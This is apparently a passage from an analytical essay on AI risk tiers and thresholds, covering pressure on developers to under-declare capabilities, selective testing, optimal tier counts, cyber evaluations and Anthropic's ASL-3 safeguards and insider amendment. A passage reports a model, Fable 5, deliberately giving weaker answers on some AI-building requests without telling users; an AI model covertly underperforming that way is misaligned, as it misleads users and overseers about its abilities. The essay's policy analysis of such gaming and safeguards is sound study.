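AI companies are in a similar position to these employers, since they do most of the testing, know the most about the results and usually decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold. But researchers can check a French company's headcount against payroll records. There is no equivalent record of a model's dangerous abilities, so an outsider who suspects under-reporting has nothing exact to compare with the company's claim.

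### Pressure inside Anthropic

The best evidence from inside an AI company is an account by Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy. Writing in a personal capacity in February 2026, he described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models had not reached its higher capability thresholds for weapons and AI research. He felt similar pressure to declare that the company's safeguards were on course to be strong enough. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls as a result.

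The reason Karnofsky gave closely matches the notch model. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds would have required Anthropic to pause or slow its work, at great cost to the company. He saw little public benefit in that, because competitors would have carried on. He also thought Anthropic could not realistically build the required safeguards in time without pausing, possibly for several years. According to GovAI, Anthropic gave this incentive not to declare crossings as one of its reasons for rewriting the policy.

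Karnofsky had a reason to emphasise the pressure, because he was defending the removal of the rule he blamed for it. But employees seldom volunteer that their company has a motive to understate danger, so his account is good evidence that the pressure existed. It is weaker evidence that the pressure had no effect, because he was involved in the work and did not describe the individual decisions in enough detail for anyone to check them.

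The old policy also had an escape clause. From the policy's second version onward, this clause allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. GovAI points out that relying on it would have given Anthropic an incentive to argue that its own model added little to the risk from other developers' models, even when that was untrue.

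### Did Anthropic move the line?

Version 3.0 also changed the thresholds for AI research. Previously, a model reached the lower of two thresholds if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and Anthropic then had to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The higher threshold required a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. GovAI reports that version 3.0 replaced both with a single threshold based on the higher one, and that Anthropic no longer promises to make the case that the lower one required.

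Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had said that it was struggling to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed one of its research thresholds, so the rewrite could look like an attempt to avoid the consequences of a crossing. But Karnofsky wrote that he had been pushing for it since February 2025, a year before Opus 4.6 came out. The rewrite also left existing safeguards in place and introduced regular public reports on risk. GovAI's researchers disliked the changes at first but became more positive as they studied them, partly because they thought it better for the company to admit to constraints than to retain promises it would not follow.

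Anthropic may have had sound reasons to drop the lower threshold and also found it convenient to do so. The revision reduced the pressure to misjudge models partly by removing an obligation the company might soon have had to meet.

### Compute lines and weakened models

Nobody seems to have published evidence that developers bunch just below legal thresholds on training compute, such as the EU's 10²⁵ operations. A developer could easily aim just under one, because it chooses how much compute to use and can measure it accurately. Bunching would therefore be unsurprising, but hard to detect.

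Holding back to stay below a compute line is hard to detect because there are few large models and many developers do not publish how much computation they used. Sallee and Slemrod had 249 cars right beside the tax lines, and 60% were on the lower-tax side. With only ten AI models beside a compute line, six or more would fall below it by chance 38% of the time. Leading developers have also tended to increase their training compute by large multiples, so many of their models will pass a line without being close to it. The lack of evidence is only a weak reason to think that smaller developers do not hold back.

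There also seems to be no public case of a developer weakening a model's dangerous skills to keep it in a lower tier. Developers sometimes remove hazardous material from training data, but they can have good safety reasons to do this whether or not a threshold is near. An outsider would need internal records, or a comparison with what the developer would otherwise have built, to show that a tier line was the reason.

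### Crossings that companies declared

AI companies have also said that a threshold was crossed when they could have argued for delay. Anthropic gave Opus 4 ASL-3 safeguards without proof that it needed them, and OpenAI rated Astra Critical although this disrupted its own research. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its automated-research threshold, three months after METR calculated that it was just short. One result can't show that developers bunch just below thresholds, although a result so close to the line does raise suspicion. Anthropic had also given METR the information it needed for the calculation.

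These decisions are evidence against the idea that companies will always find a way to stay below a line. But they fit the notch model quite well, because crossing a line often imposed only a limited burden. Anthropic already had its ASL-3 safeguards ready, and by the time it declared the research threshold met, its policy no longer required a pause. Astra is the best counterexample, although OpenAI made that decision soon after the Hugging Face break-in, when it already had reason to tighten security.

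These cases are also a biased sample, because the public sees only the crossings that companies declare, not the ones they miss or choose not to declare. The three declarations show that companies sometimes accept the burden of a higher tier, but not how often they avoid it.

### Making it less worthwhile to stay below

A simple remedy for selective testing is to make developers report and average all valid tests. Sallee and Slemrod note that US rules require this of carmakers, which limits what they can gain by repeating a test until they get a lucky result. In the earlier example, a developer that ran three tests on a model at 9 and kept the lowest score had a 40% chance of reporting a result below 8. If it had to average all three, the chance would fall to about 4%. The rule would not help if the developer put too little effort into every test, so someone would also have to set a minimum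 standard for that effort.

Outside testers could set that standard and check the results. Anthropic's policy requires external review only in narrow cases. GovAI argues that the company is mostly "grading its own homework", and that it could help outside reviewers become established by committing to work with them. Karnofsky cautioned that Anthropic has almost no experience with such reviews, and that impartial reviewers may be hard to find because many of its employees have social ties to people in AI safety and could be major donors to the nonprofits that might do the work. A reviewer that depends on the company for access or money may feel some of the same pressure as the company's own staff.

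Penalties could also deter false declarations. If a false declaration saves a developer $50 million and an outside check has a 25% chance of catching it, the penalty must exceed $200 million to make honesty cheaper. Kasirzadeh proposed tying developers' financial obligations to how accurately they classify their models. The French case offers some support for penalties. Companies risked heavy fines for errors in their payroll records and almost nothing for errors on the tax form, and the spike appeared only on the tax form. But the tax form was also the one the public saw, so companies had more to gain by changing it.

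For AI, it would be easier to penalize developers for testing too little than for misjudging how dangerous a model is. A regulator may never learn how dangerous the model really is, but it can check whether the developer ran the agreed tests, gave testers enough time and reported everything they found. It would have to punish missing tests as well as false reports, because otherwise a developer could avoid a penalty by skipping tests.

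Smaller jumps would weaken the incentive to stay below a line. A policy could replace the single $50 million step with five steps of $10 million, spaced five points apart. Developers would then stop below a line only if they would otherwise have finished less than one point above it, so none would give up more than one point of capability, compared with up to five under the single step. A developer just above a line would save $10 million, instead of $50 million, by understating its result.

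Developers can make some jumps smaller by preparing safeguards early, as Anthropic did for ASL-3. This is much harder at the thresholds where Karnofsky felt the most pressure, because security against the most capable governments comes in large steps and is not yet achievable.

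## How many tiers are useful?

Adding tiers makes the jumps between them smaller, which wastes less protection and gives developers less reason to stay just below a line. But someone has to define each tier, build its safeguards and check which models belong in it. A simple calculation suggests that the burden of adding another tier often outweighs the benefit after only three to five tiers.

### Excess protection against the cost of a tier

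Suppose each model is scored from 0 to 1 by how much protection it needs, and the scores are spread evenly. A developer divides the scale into n equal tiers and gives each tier safeguards strong enough for its riskiest model. Every model then has enough protection, but those below the top of their tier have more than they need.

Suppose also that the loss from this excess is k times its square, so that doubling the excess quadruples the loss. With a single tier, a model at 0.4 gets safeguards meant for a model at 1, so the excess is 0.6 and the loss is 0.36k. With two tiers, the same model gets safeguards meant for a model at 0.5, so the excess is 0.1 and the loss is 0.01k.

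Within a tier of width 1/n, the excess x is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1/n. The average loss is therefore

n × ∫ kx² dx (from 0 to 1/n) = k/(3n²).

One tier gives an average loss of k/3 and two tiers give k/12, so the second tier removes three quarters of the loss. A third tier removes another 14% of the one-tier loss, and a fourth removes 5%.

Now let each tier cost f to define, build and audit. The total cost is k/(3n²) + fn. It is lowest where the saving from a little more n equals f, which happens when 2k/(3n³) = f, or

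n = (2k/3f)^(1/3).

If k is 81 and f is 1, the formula gives 3.8, and the best whole number is four:

| Tiers | Average loss from excess protection | Cost of the tiers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.00 | 1 | 28.00 |
| 2 | 6.75 | 2 | 8.75 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| 4 | 1.69 | 4 | 5.69 |
| 5 | 1.08 | 5 | 6.08 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 10 | 10.27 |

Nobody has measured k or f for AI safeguards, and the values used here are invented. But the best number of tiers depends on the cube root of k/f, so it changes slowly. Doubling k raises it from four to five, and halving k lowers it to three. The best number is between three and five whenever k is between about 22 and 245 times f. Choosing three or five tiers when four would be best adds less than 7% to the total, while using only one makes the total almost five times as large.

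### What changes if the assumptions fail

The squared loss is a guess about how excess protection does harm. It fits a case in which slightly oversensitive filters annoy few people and very oversensitive ones make a model useless. If each extra unit of protection did the same damage, the average loss would be k/(2n). A second tier would remove only half of that loss, but later tiers would reduce the loss by more than they do under the squared loss. With the same k and f, the best number of tiers would be six.

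Models may also be unevenly spread, in which case the developer should set tier boundaries closer together where there are many models and farther apart where there are few. A single company often has only a handful of current models, so a scheme with many tiers could easily leave some empty.

The cost f is a tier's cost divided by the number of models that share it. If eight times as many models used the same scheme, f would fall to an eighth and the best number of tiers would double. An industry-wide standard could therefore justify more tiers than one company's policy, as long as companies shared the work of defining and testing them.

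The best number of tiers may be higher than the formula gives, because the formula leaves out one benefit of smaller steps, which is that they reduce the temptation to understate a model's abilities. But some safeguards, especially those against theft, can only be strengthened in large steps. If a developer can choose between only three strengths of security, a fourth security tier would have the same requirements as one of the other three.

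The assumption that the scale stops at 1 is the one most clearly at odds with AI. Models keep improving, so the top tier has no riskiest model for which a developer could design safeguards. Unlike dividing the middle of the scale, adding a tier at the top marks the point at which the strongest existing safeguards stop being enough. The harm this tier prevents could be far greater than any harm included in the formula.

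### Coarse matching

Economists have reached a similar conclusion about sorting people into classes. McAfee (2002), in *Coarse Matching*, started from the rolling blackouts that California had used to ration electricity. Everyone except a few customers, such as hospitals, took a turn without power, however much they needed it. A supplier could in principle rank every customer by how much they would pay for reliability and cut off the lowest first. McAfee asked how much of the benefit of a full ranking the supplier could get with just two classes, high priority and low priority.

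In his model, a customer who values power at x and receives it with probability y gets a benefit of xy. If both quantities are evenly spread between 0 and 1, treating everyone alike gives an average benefit of 1/4, and a perfect ranking gives 1/3. Two equal classes give 5/16, which is three quarters of the way from 1/4 to 1/3. The tier calculation also gave three quarters, because both losses shrink with the square of a class's width.

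McAfee proved more generally that two classes divided at the average achieve at least half of the possible gain. Let P(x) be the share of customers with values below x, and p(x) the density of customers at x. The proof requires P(x)/p(x) to rise and (1 − P(x))/p(x) to fall as x increases, and the same must hold for the probabilities of service. Many familiar distributions meet these conditions. Two classes achieve about 75% of the gain if customers' values and the probabilities of service both follow a one-tailed exponential distribution, and about 64% if both follow a normal distribution.

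The result fails for populations with very long tails. McAfee constructed a family of distributions in which the share of the gain that two classes capture falls towards zero as the tails get longer. Separating the highest values from the middle matters so much that the dividing line has to move far up the scale, leaving everything else in one class. AI risk could be distributed this way. If one model in a hundred carries most of the danger, a line at the average would give it the same safeguards as many much safer models.

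McAfee's proof covers only two classes, but he cites work by the economist Robert Wilson showing that the loss with n priority classes shrinks in proportion to 1/n². Shao's *Generalized coarse matching* (2016) derives upper bounds on the loss that shrink at the same rate for a much wider range of matching problems. The value of extra tiers therefore falls rapidly beyond the simple model above, too.

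The analogy with safeguards is reasonably close in one respect, because the harm they prevent is a product, like xy. It equals R × e, where R is the harm a model would do without safeguards and e is the share of that harm they stop. A company with a fixed number of expert reviewers, for example, would prevent the most harm by assigning the best ones to its most dangerous models.

But an AI company can build more safeguards, while McAfee's supplier can only divide the power there is. His theorem is also about average benefit, and one badly protected model could cause a catastrophe even if the average is good. Electricity customers pay to enter the higher class, whereas AI developers have a reason to avoid it. *Coarse Matching with Incomplete Information* (Hoppe, Moldovanu and Ozdenoren, 2008) studies two-class schemes in which people know their own quality and others don't, which is closer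 to a developer's position. But people in those schemes gain from being matched with better partners, so they have no reason to understate their quality.

### Tiers narrower than the test error

A tier is useful only if tests can place models in it. Suppose a test's errors follow a normal distribution, and consider a model exactly in the middle of its tier, with other tiers on both sides. The chance that one test puts it in the right tier depends on how wide the tier is compared with the standard deviation of the test:

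| Width of the tier | Chance of the right tier |
|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 38% |
| 2 standard deviations | 68% |
| 3 standard deviations | 87% |
| 4 standard deviations | 95% |

These are the best cases, because models nearer a boundary are misclassified more often. If the test error has a standard deviation of 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1, ten tiers would each be one standard deviation wide. Two independent testers would then agree on the tier of a mid-tier model only about 27% of the time, so an outside auditor could hardly confirm a company's classification. For 95% accuracy, each tier would have to be 0.4 wide, so only two would fit, or five if the test error were halved.

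A mistake between two narrow tiers does less damage than one between two wide tiers, because the safeguards differ less. But narrow tiers still add cost for little benefit. If too little protection is no worse than too much, test error adds k times the square of its standard deviation to the average loss. With k at 81 and a standard deviation of 0.1, test error adds 0.81 however many tiers there are, while the width of the tiers adds only 0.27 when there are ten. The developer would do better to spend money on a more accurate test than on an eleventh tier.

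Tests can also be too easy to measure the most capable models. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures the length of hacking task, in hours of an expert's time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. The longest task in its set takes 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process. AISI could therefore tell that the model's ability exceeded most of the test's range, but not by how much. If a policy had one tier starting at 20 hours and another at 40, this test could not have shown whether the model had reached either.

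The wet-lab trial of novices was no more precise. Its range for the effect of AI was so wide that it would cover several tiers in any scheme with separate tiers for 1.5-fold and twofold improvements.

### Whether risk has natural steps

All this assumes that risk rises smoothly and that the developer has to choose where to divide it into tiers. If dangerous abilities arrived in sudden jumps, the jumps would show where to put the boundaries and how many to have.

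Google DeepMind plans on the assumption that large jumps in AI capabilities are rare. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes this as "approximate continuity", the assumption that general capabilities won't make a large, discontinuous jump as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. Progress could still be fast, because if AI speeds up research, inputs could grow very quickly and capabilities could change a great deal within a few months. The assumption allows a company to test its safety methods on each generation of models and prepare for the next few, instead of preparing for AI of unlimited ability all at once.

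AISI's results from December 2026 look like a counterexample. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while both Astra models succeeded in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the number of completed runs as 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The models ran with their cyber safeguards off, and a configuration error gave them extra access at the start.

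However, a complete attack is a poor measure of how suddenly an ability arrived, because a model has to get every step right. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and a model's chance of success at each step is independent of the others:

| Success at each step | Success at the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

A model could improve steadily at the individual steps of an attack while its success rate on the whole attack went from almost 0% to almost 100%. Real steps aren't independent, since a model that fails at one can often try another route, but the general effect is the same.

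On AISI's easier network, which has 32 steps, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview, when AISI first tested it, completed an average of 22 steps and finished in 3 of 10 attempts. The average rose by about a third, while the success rate went from zero to 30%. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, so the success rate also took some values between zero and 100%.

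Graded tests of Sol and GPT-6 Astra support the same conclusion. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports their success rates on attacks against real software and hardware, grouped by difficulty. Between Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, and stayed at zero for the most difficult group. These gains are large for one generation, but they look much less abrupt than the Zero Energy results.

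Progress hasn't been perfectly smooth either. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above that trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. None of this settles whether Shah and colleagues are right, because their assumption is about how capability responds to inputs. Testing it would require knowing how much more computing power and research went into Astra than into Sol.

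Even if skill grows smoothly, the harm from a particular attack can jump. A company may lose very little if its network resists 31 stages of a 32-stage attack, but lose everything if it fails at all 32. But targets are breached at different times. A small, weakly defended test network was breached in April 2026, the Astra models later breached a hardened one, and the hardest of Irregular's challenges have not been solved yet. Across all the targets in the world, these separate jumps add up to a nearly smooth increase in harm. The jumps can suggest sensible places to divide tiers, but they don't determine how many tiers to have.

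The Zero Energy results give a practical reason to avoid very fine tiers. If there had been separate tiers for success rates of 25%, 50% and 75%, a single generation of models would have passed through all of them. If each new model jumps several tiers, the ones in between never apply to any model, although a developer may still find them useful for planning.

### Tier counts in other fields

Other fields mostly use four or five levels. Biosafety has four, based partly on real differences between germs, such as whether they spread through the air and whether a treatment exists.

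Industrial control systems have four safety integrity levels, each covering a tenfold range of risk reduction. For a safety function that acts only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, level 1 means reducing the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and level 4 by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. In the terms used earlier, e is between 90% and 99% at level 1 and between 99.99% and 99.999% at level 4. Risk reduction is continuous, with no natural break at a factor of 100 or 1,000. Engineers can use the levels because they have failure records for valves, sensors and switches, and can estimate the reduction to within a factor of ten, which AI developers usually can't do.

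Each of RAND's five security levels for model weights corresponds to a class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. These groups differ in money, skill and patience, so the boundaries between levels are not entirely arbitrary, though a well-funded criminal group can resemble a weak state.

The similar numbers are weak evidence that four or five is right for AI. Anthropic modelled its levels on the biosafety ones, so its original plan for five was not independent. By the simple formula, thousands of laboratories or factories sharing one scheme should also support many more than four levels. They may use so few because each site has to train its own staff and build its own facilities, or because people can't reliably judge finer differences. Both reasons would apply to AI companies too.

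*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) summarises the most direct discussion of tiers for AI, which took place at a meeting of experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The paper uses four tiers as an illustration, "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable", but doesn't recommend any particular number. It argues that the number of tiers and the cutoffs between them should depend on how much risk society will tolerate and on the sources of each kind of risk. It also argues that governments and the public should set that tolerance, because companies should not decide alone how much danger other people face.

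Caputo and colleagues recommend defining tiers by the likelihood and severity of harm where experts can estimate both, which they think may be possible for cyberattacks. Where estimates would be too uncertain, they suggest using representative scenarios, with capability levels as a last resort. The top tier would be a full scenario, and lower tiers would be partial versions of it. They also want developers to classify each system repeatedly, from before training until after release, and favour more standardised methods so that regulators can compare companies and add up their risks.

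Their advice on safety buffers affects how many tiers are useful. They recommend a buffer that matches the likely measurement error and is larger in higher tiers, where mistakes are worse. Suppose a developer has four tiers, each 0.25 wide, and a buffer of 0.2. In each of the lower three tiers, four fifths of the models would be close enough to the next tier to get its safeguards. Better tests would allow a smaller buffer, so more models would get the safeguards designed for their own tier.

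### Splitting and merging the AI research threshold

Anthropic has tried both more and fewer thresholds for AI research. In March 2025 it split its research threshold in two, a lower threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work and a higher one for dramatically accelerating AI progress. It set the higher threshold at a roughly 1,000-fold increase in effective computing power in one year, compared with a normal increase of 35-fold.

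The two thresholds and an earlier checkpoint in effect gave Anthropic three steps on one scale. A model reached the checkpoint when it could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Reaching it meant more testing, and Anthropic aimed to have ASL-3 security in place or nearly so by then. The lower threshold required ASL-3 security. The higher one required at least ASL-4 security, meant to stop theft by states, and Anthropic expected that it might need more.

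The split was reasonable under the simple model. Automating a junior researcher's job falls far short of doubling the pace of a whole field, and protecting a model against states is far more expensive than protecting it against criminals. With a single threshold, Anthropic would have had to either buy the expensive security very early or wait too long before adding any.

According to GovAI, Anthropic went back to a single threshold in February 2026, keeping only the higher of the two. The remaining threshold was still hard to measure, and in August METR's figure of 1.97 fell just short of the required doubling.

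A lower threshold could have helped at that point. If Anthropic had also set one at a 1.5-fold acceleration, the company would clearly have been past it by METR's figure, and some extra protection could have started while people were still arguing about the doubling. OpenAI has also reduced its levels, from four to two, but it kept a High level for AI self-improvement below its Critical one.

Anthropic seems to accept that one threshold may be too few. In a note in the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic wrote that it "may be sensible" to add thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure, and that these could trigger less demanding versions of the same safeguards. It has not said what those thresholds would be.

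## What is bundled into each tier, and should it be?

A tier can switch on several safeguards at once, such as filters, monitoring and protection of the model's weights. It can also cover several kinds of harm. A model that is dangerous only in biology then gets the same safeguards as one that is also dangerous in cyberattacks and automated research.

Anthropic's first policy bundled both dangers and safeguards, because it put a whole model in one class and gave each class its own set of safeguards. OpenAI rates each danger separately, but a High rating for biology can still require several safeguards at once. Anthropic's remark in March 2025 that capability thresholds do not naturally fall into groups was about bundling dangers, not safeguards.

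Anthropic kept its safeguards grouped, however. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 matched them to thresholds as follows:

| Threshold | Deployment safeguards | Security safeguards | Also required |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3: helps people with basic training to make weapons | ASL-3 | ASL-3 | Nothing |
| CBRN-4: substantially helps state weapons programmes | ASL-4 expected | ASL-4 expected | Nothing |
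| AI R&D-4: automates an entry-level researcher's work | No upgrade | ASL-3 | A written case that the risks from misaligned AI are acceptable |
| AI R&D-5: dramatically accelerates AI progress | No upgrade | At least ASL-4 | A similar case expected |

Anthropic's capability threshold numbers matched its safeguard level numbers for weapons but not for AI research, where AI R&D-4 required ASL-3 security. Cyberattacks had no threshold, and Anthropic instead listed them as a capability to keep investigating, partly because the same skills help defenders.

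### What ASL-3 contains

ASL-3 has two halves, a Deployment Standard against misuse by people who use the model and a Security Standard against theft of its weights.

The deployment half targets universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a subject. The real-time filters are the first layer. Anthropic also runs slower, more accurate checks on conversations afterwards, pays outsiders who report jailbreaks, and works with firms that look for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets. When someone finds a jailbreak, staff can use a model to generate many similar attacks, then train the filters on them. Anthropic aims to do this within days or weeks, depending on how serious the threat is.

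The security half covers six routes to the weights: employees' devices, suppliers, physical break-ins, cloud systems, turning limited access into broader access, and copying data out of the company. Company laptops block unapproved software, for example, and some changes to sensitive code need extra reviewers. Decoys help expose intruders already inside.

Both halves leave a good deal out:

| Half | Covers | Leaves out |
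|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Universal jailbreaks that give people with basic training extended help with CBRN weapons | Narrower jailbreaks, single facts that are easy to find, and all other dangers |
| Security | Hacktivists, criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, untargeted state attacks, and employees without access to systems that process the weights | States that target Anthropic specifically, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and employees who have or can request that access |

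Anthropic stated at launch that the ASL-3 deployment measures did not aim to address anything unrelated to CBRN weapons, so readers can infer little from the label "ASL-3" about how well a model is protected against use in cyberattacks. The security measures have a broader effect, because a thief who copies the weights gets every ability the model has.

### The insider amendment

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it announced the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that its security had to withstand. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), a commentary on LessWrong, discusses the previous wording, in which Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new wording excluded all insiders working for a state and all "sophisticated insiders".

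"Sophisticated" here refers to access rather than skill. It covers anyone who has standing access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process the weights. Anthropic called the change a minor revision to a footnote.

Anthropic gave a reason for each of the two dangers that required ASL-3 security. It said the biological threat depends on many people getting an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights. At the lower research threshold, Anthropic was mainly worried about AI systems sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't require theft.

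The biological argument is reasonable but incomplete. A jailbreak posted online can reach thousands of people in a day, while stolen weights are at first available only to the thief. But the thief could publish them, and although Anthropic can repair a filter after a jailbreak, it can't recall published weights.

Critics were especially suspicious that Anthropic lowered the standard days before it had to meet it. They asked why it would do so unless its defences met the new wording but not the old. Public evidence doesn't show whether this suspicion was correct. Anthropic might instead have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep, or noticed late that the wording required more than Anthropic had intended.

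Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) makes the suspicion somewhat more plausible. He recalls that people disagreed about what ASL-3 security required. Some thought it meant preventing even a skilled employee with authorised access to the weights from stealing them, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it did not require protection against sophisticated insiders, and he thinks Anthropic probably met this lower standard even without its limits on outgoing data. If the first group read the old policy correctly, Anthropic would have struggled to comply in May 2025.

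The critics also doubted that a company can stop protecting against insiders and still keep out criminals. Hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account. If one engineer with access could steal the weights, a criminal group that hijacked the engineer's account might be able to do the same, and the amended standard still requires protection against criminal groups. Anthropic's rule that a second person must approve access to the weights helps against both, but the standard no longer requires protection against the engineer.

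Six months later, people still disagreed about who counted as an insider. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, pointed out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude in their own data centres. He argued that senior executives there could order a corporate espionage team to copy the weights from machines their company physically controls. Since Anthropic's policy covered attacks by corporate espionage teams, he thought Anthropic was probably breaking it.

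Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that ASL-3 protections applied in every cloud environment. Karnofsky said the May amendment had put this threat out of scope. He counted people at partner companies with authorised access as insiders, and said his main concern at this level of capability was individual terrorists and small groups. Habryka estimated that this reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others had imagined 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights. But the policy refers to access to systems that process the weights, which could cover many more people. Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version.

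Habryka did not think the arrangement was especially reckless, and estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider such a theft worth attempting within a year. His complaint was that outsiders could not tell what Anthropic had promised.

### The case for bundling

The best reason to bundle safeguards is that some are of little use alone. Suppose a model has an R of 16 and a tolerance of 1, and that 12 of the 16 would come from misuse of the company's own service and 4 from stolen weights. Filters that stop 95% of the misuse reduce the total only to 4.6, and security that stops 95% of the thefts reduces it only to 12.2. Using both reduces it to 0.8, which is within the tolerance.

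This depends on how the harm divides between the two routes. If theft accounted for only 0.2 of the 16, the filters alone would bring the total down to 0.99. Anthropic made this kind of argument for the amendment. But the division can change, because better filters give attackers more reason to try theft instead.

The deployment safeguards in a tier also depend on each other. Staff can't repair a jailbreak they never detect, so rapid repair needs monitoring. Anthropic can exempt trusted researchers from its filters only if it vets them and monitors how they use the model. A developer that activated these measures one at a time could easily end up exempting users with no way to notice abuse.

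Bundling also makes a launch simpler to manage. If three dangers each have three possible levels, rating them separately produces 27 combinations, while a shared scale has only three levels. Filters affect engineers, customer support and the companies that host the model, and they all need to know which rules apply. Anthropic required its hosting partners to have equivalent security controls, and asking another company to meet one standard is easier than negotiating different measures for every model.

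Bundling safeguards into tiers also helps auditors if the contents of each tier are specific. Anthropic's ASL-3 report matches each criterion to the measures meant to satisfy it, so a reader can at least see whether anything is missing. The company's 2026 policy replaced lists of safeguards for future levels with arguments. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic promises a good argument and also decides what counts as one.

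But ASL-3 was already fairly loose. Since October 2024 it had mostly listed goals and types of evidence rather than specific controls. In the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, one commenter complained that the security standard read more like a set of themes than a commitment. They later decided that specifying controls in advance would waste effort, because nobody yet knew which would work best, and that strong outside audits would be better.

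The most exact requirement in the bundle concerns staffing, but an auditor could confirm that a company meets it without learning much about the company's security. Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to need about 5% to 10% of its employees. It reported around 8% in security-related work in May 2024, and when it activated ASL-3 a year later the figure was 5.2%, so it still passed even though the share had fallen. The fall doesn't show that security got worse, because the number of security staff may well have risen as Anthropic grew.

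### The case against bundling

The lower research threshold is the clearest case of one danger triggering a safeguard meant for another. It required ASL-3 security, which protects against theft, while the written case about misaligned AI dealt with sabotage. Anthropic said in May 2025 that this danger generally did not depend on theft, which would make the security requirement largely irrelevant. Critics thought theft mattered a great deal, since a stolen model could speed up research by a careless or hostile developer. Some considered ASL-3 security too weak and wanted ASL-4 at this threshold.

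Bundles can also delay a launch. Suppose a developer will have its filters ready in three months, its monitoring in four and its security in twelve. A strict bundle delays the model for twelve months, even if theft accounts for little of the danger. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed the company to avoid such delays by using temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network or switching to a weaker model for one subject. The company could also continue training once the security safeguards were in place, without waiting for the deployment safeguards.

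A single danger can delay a whole model even without a formal tier. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had held back its Mythos-class models from the public in April partly because they could get past cybersecurity defences. In June it released one of them, Claude Fable 5, with separate safeguards for different dangers, so users could have the model's other abilities without its full range of cyber skills.

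A drawback of separate safeguards is that each one needs its own decisions about whom to restrict, how far, and whether to tell them. Fable 5 also gave deliberately weaker answers to some requests about building advanced AI, and according to Fortune (2026) it did so without telling the user. Researchers and developers objected within hours, and Anthropic changed its approach that week.

The insider amendment illustrates a third problem, the pressure to weaken a bundle's requirements. If a standard has ten parts and each has an independent 95% chance of being ready on time, all ten will be ready only about 60% of the time. A developer that has finished nine can either finish the tenth or redefine it, and redefining it is much quicker. The incentive to redefine existed in May 2025, whether or not it led to the amendment.

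In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It gave up defining those levels instead. That was more candid than keeping the names while weakening what they required, but it also left no future bundle of safeguards that anyone could hold Anthropic to.

A bundle can also draw effort away from whatever it omits. Karnofsky worries that concentrating on model weights led Anthropic to neglect duller security improvements that would have helped against many threats. He also asks whether very strong filters on a few subjects are better than moderate filters on many. Separating the safeguards would make that choice easier to see, though it wouldn't settle it.

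### Three dangers and three safeguards

A small grid shows how much each kind of bundling adds. Suppose a model is at level 3 for biological weapons, level 2 for cyberattacks and level 1 for automated research. Each safeguard has a strength from 1, the basic protection every model gets, to 3. The strengths that each danger really calls for are:

| Danger | Level | Filters | Weight security | Internal monitoring |
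|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Cyberattacks | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Automated research | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each danger needs its own filter, so the developer has to add up the filter column. One security system and one monitoring system serve the whole model, so only the highest number in each of those columns counts. The developer could follow any of three rules:

| Rule | Filters | Security | Monitoring | Total |
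|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared level, set by the worst danger | 3 + 3 + 3 | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| A level for each danger, with every safeguard at that level | 3 + 2 + 1 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| A separate requirement for each danger and safeguard | 3 + 2 + 1 | 2 | 1 | 9 |

Giving each danger its own level saves three units on filters but none on security, because the biology rating still requires every safeguard at strength 3. To save on security, the developer must also separate the safeguards, which removes another three units.

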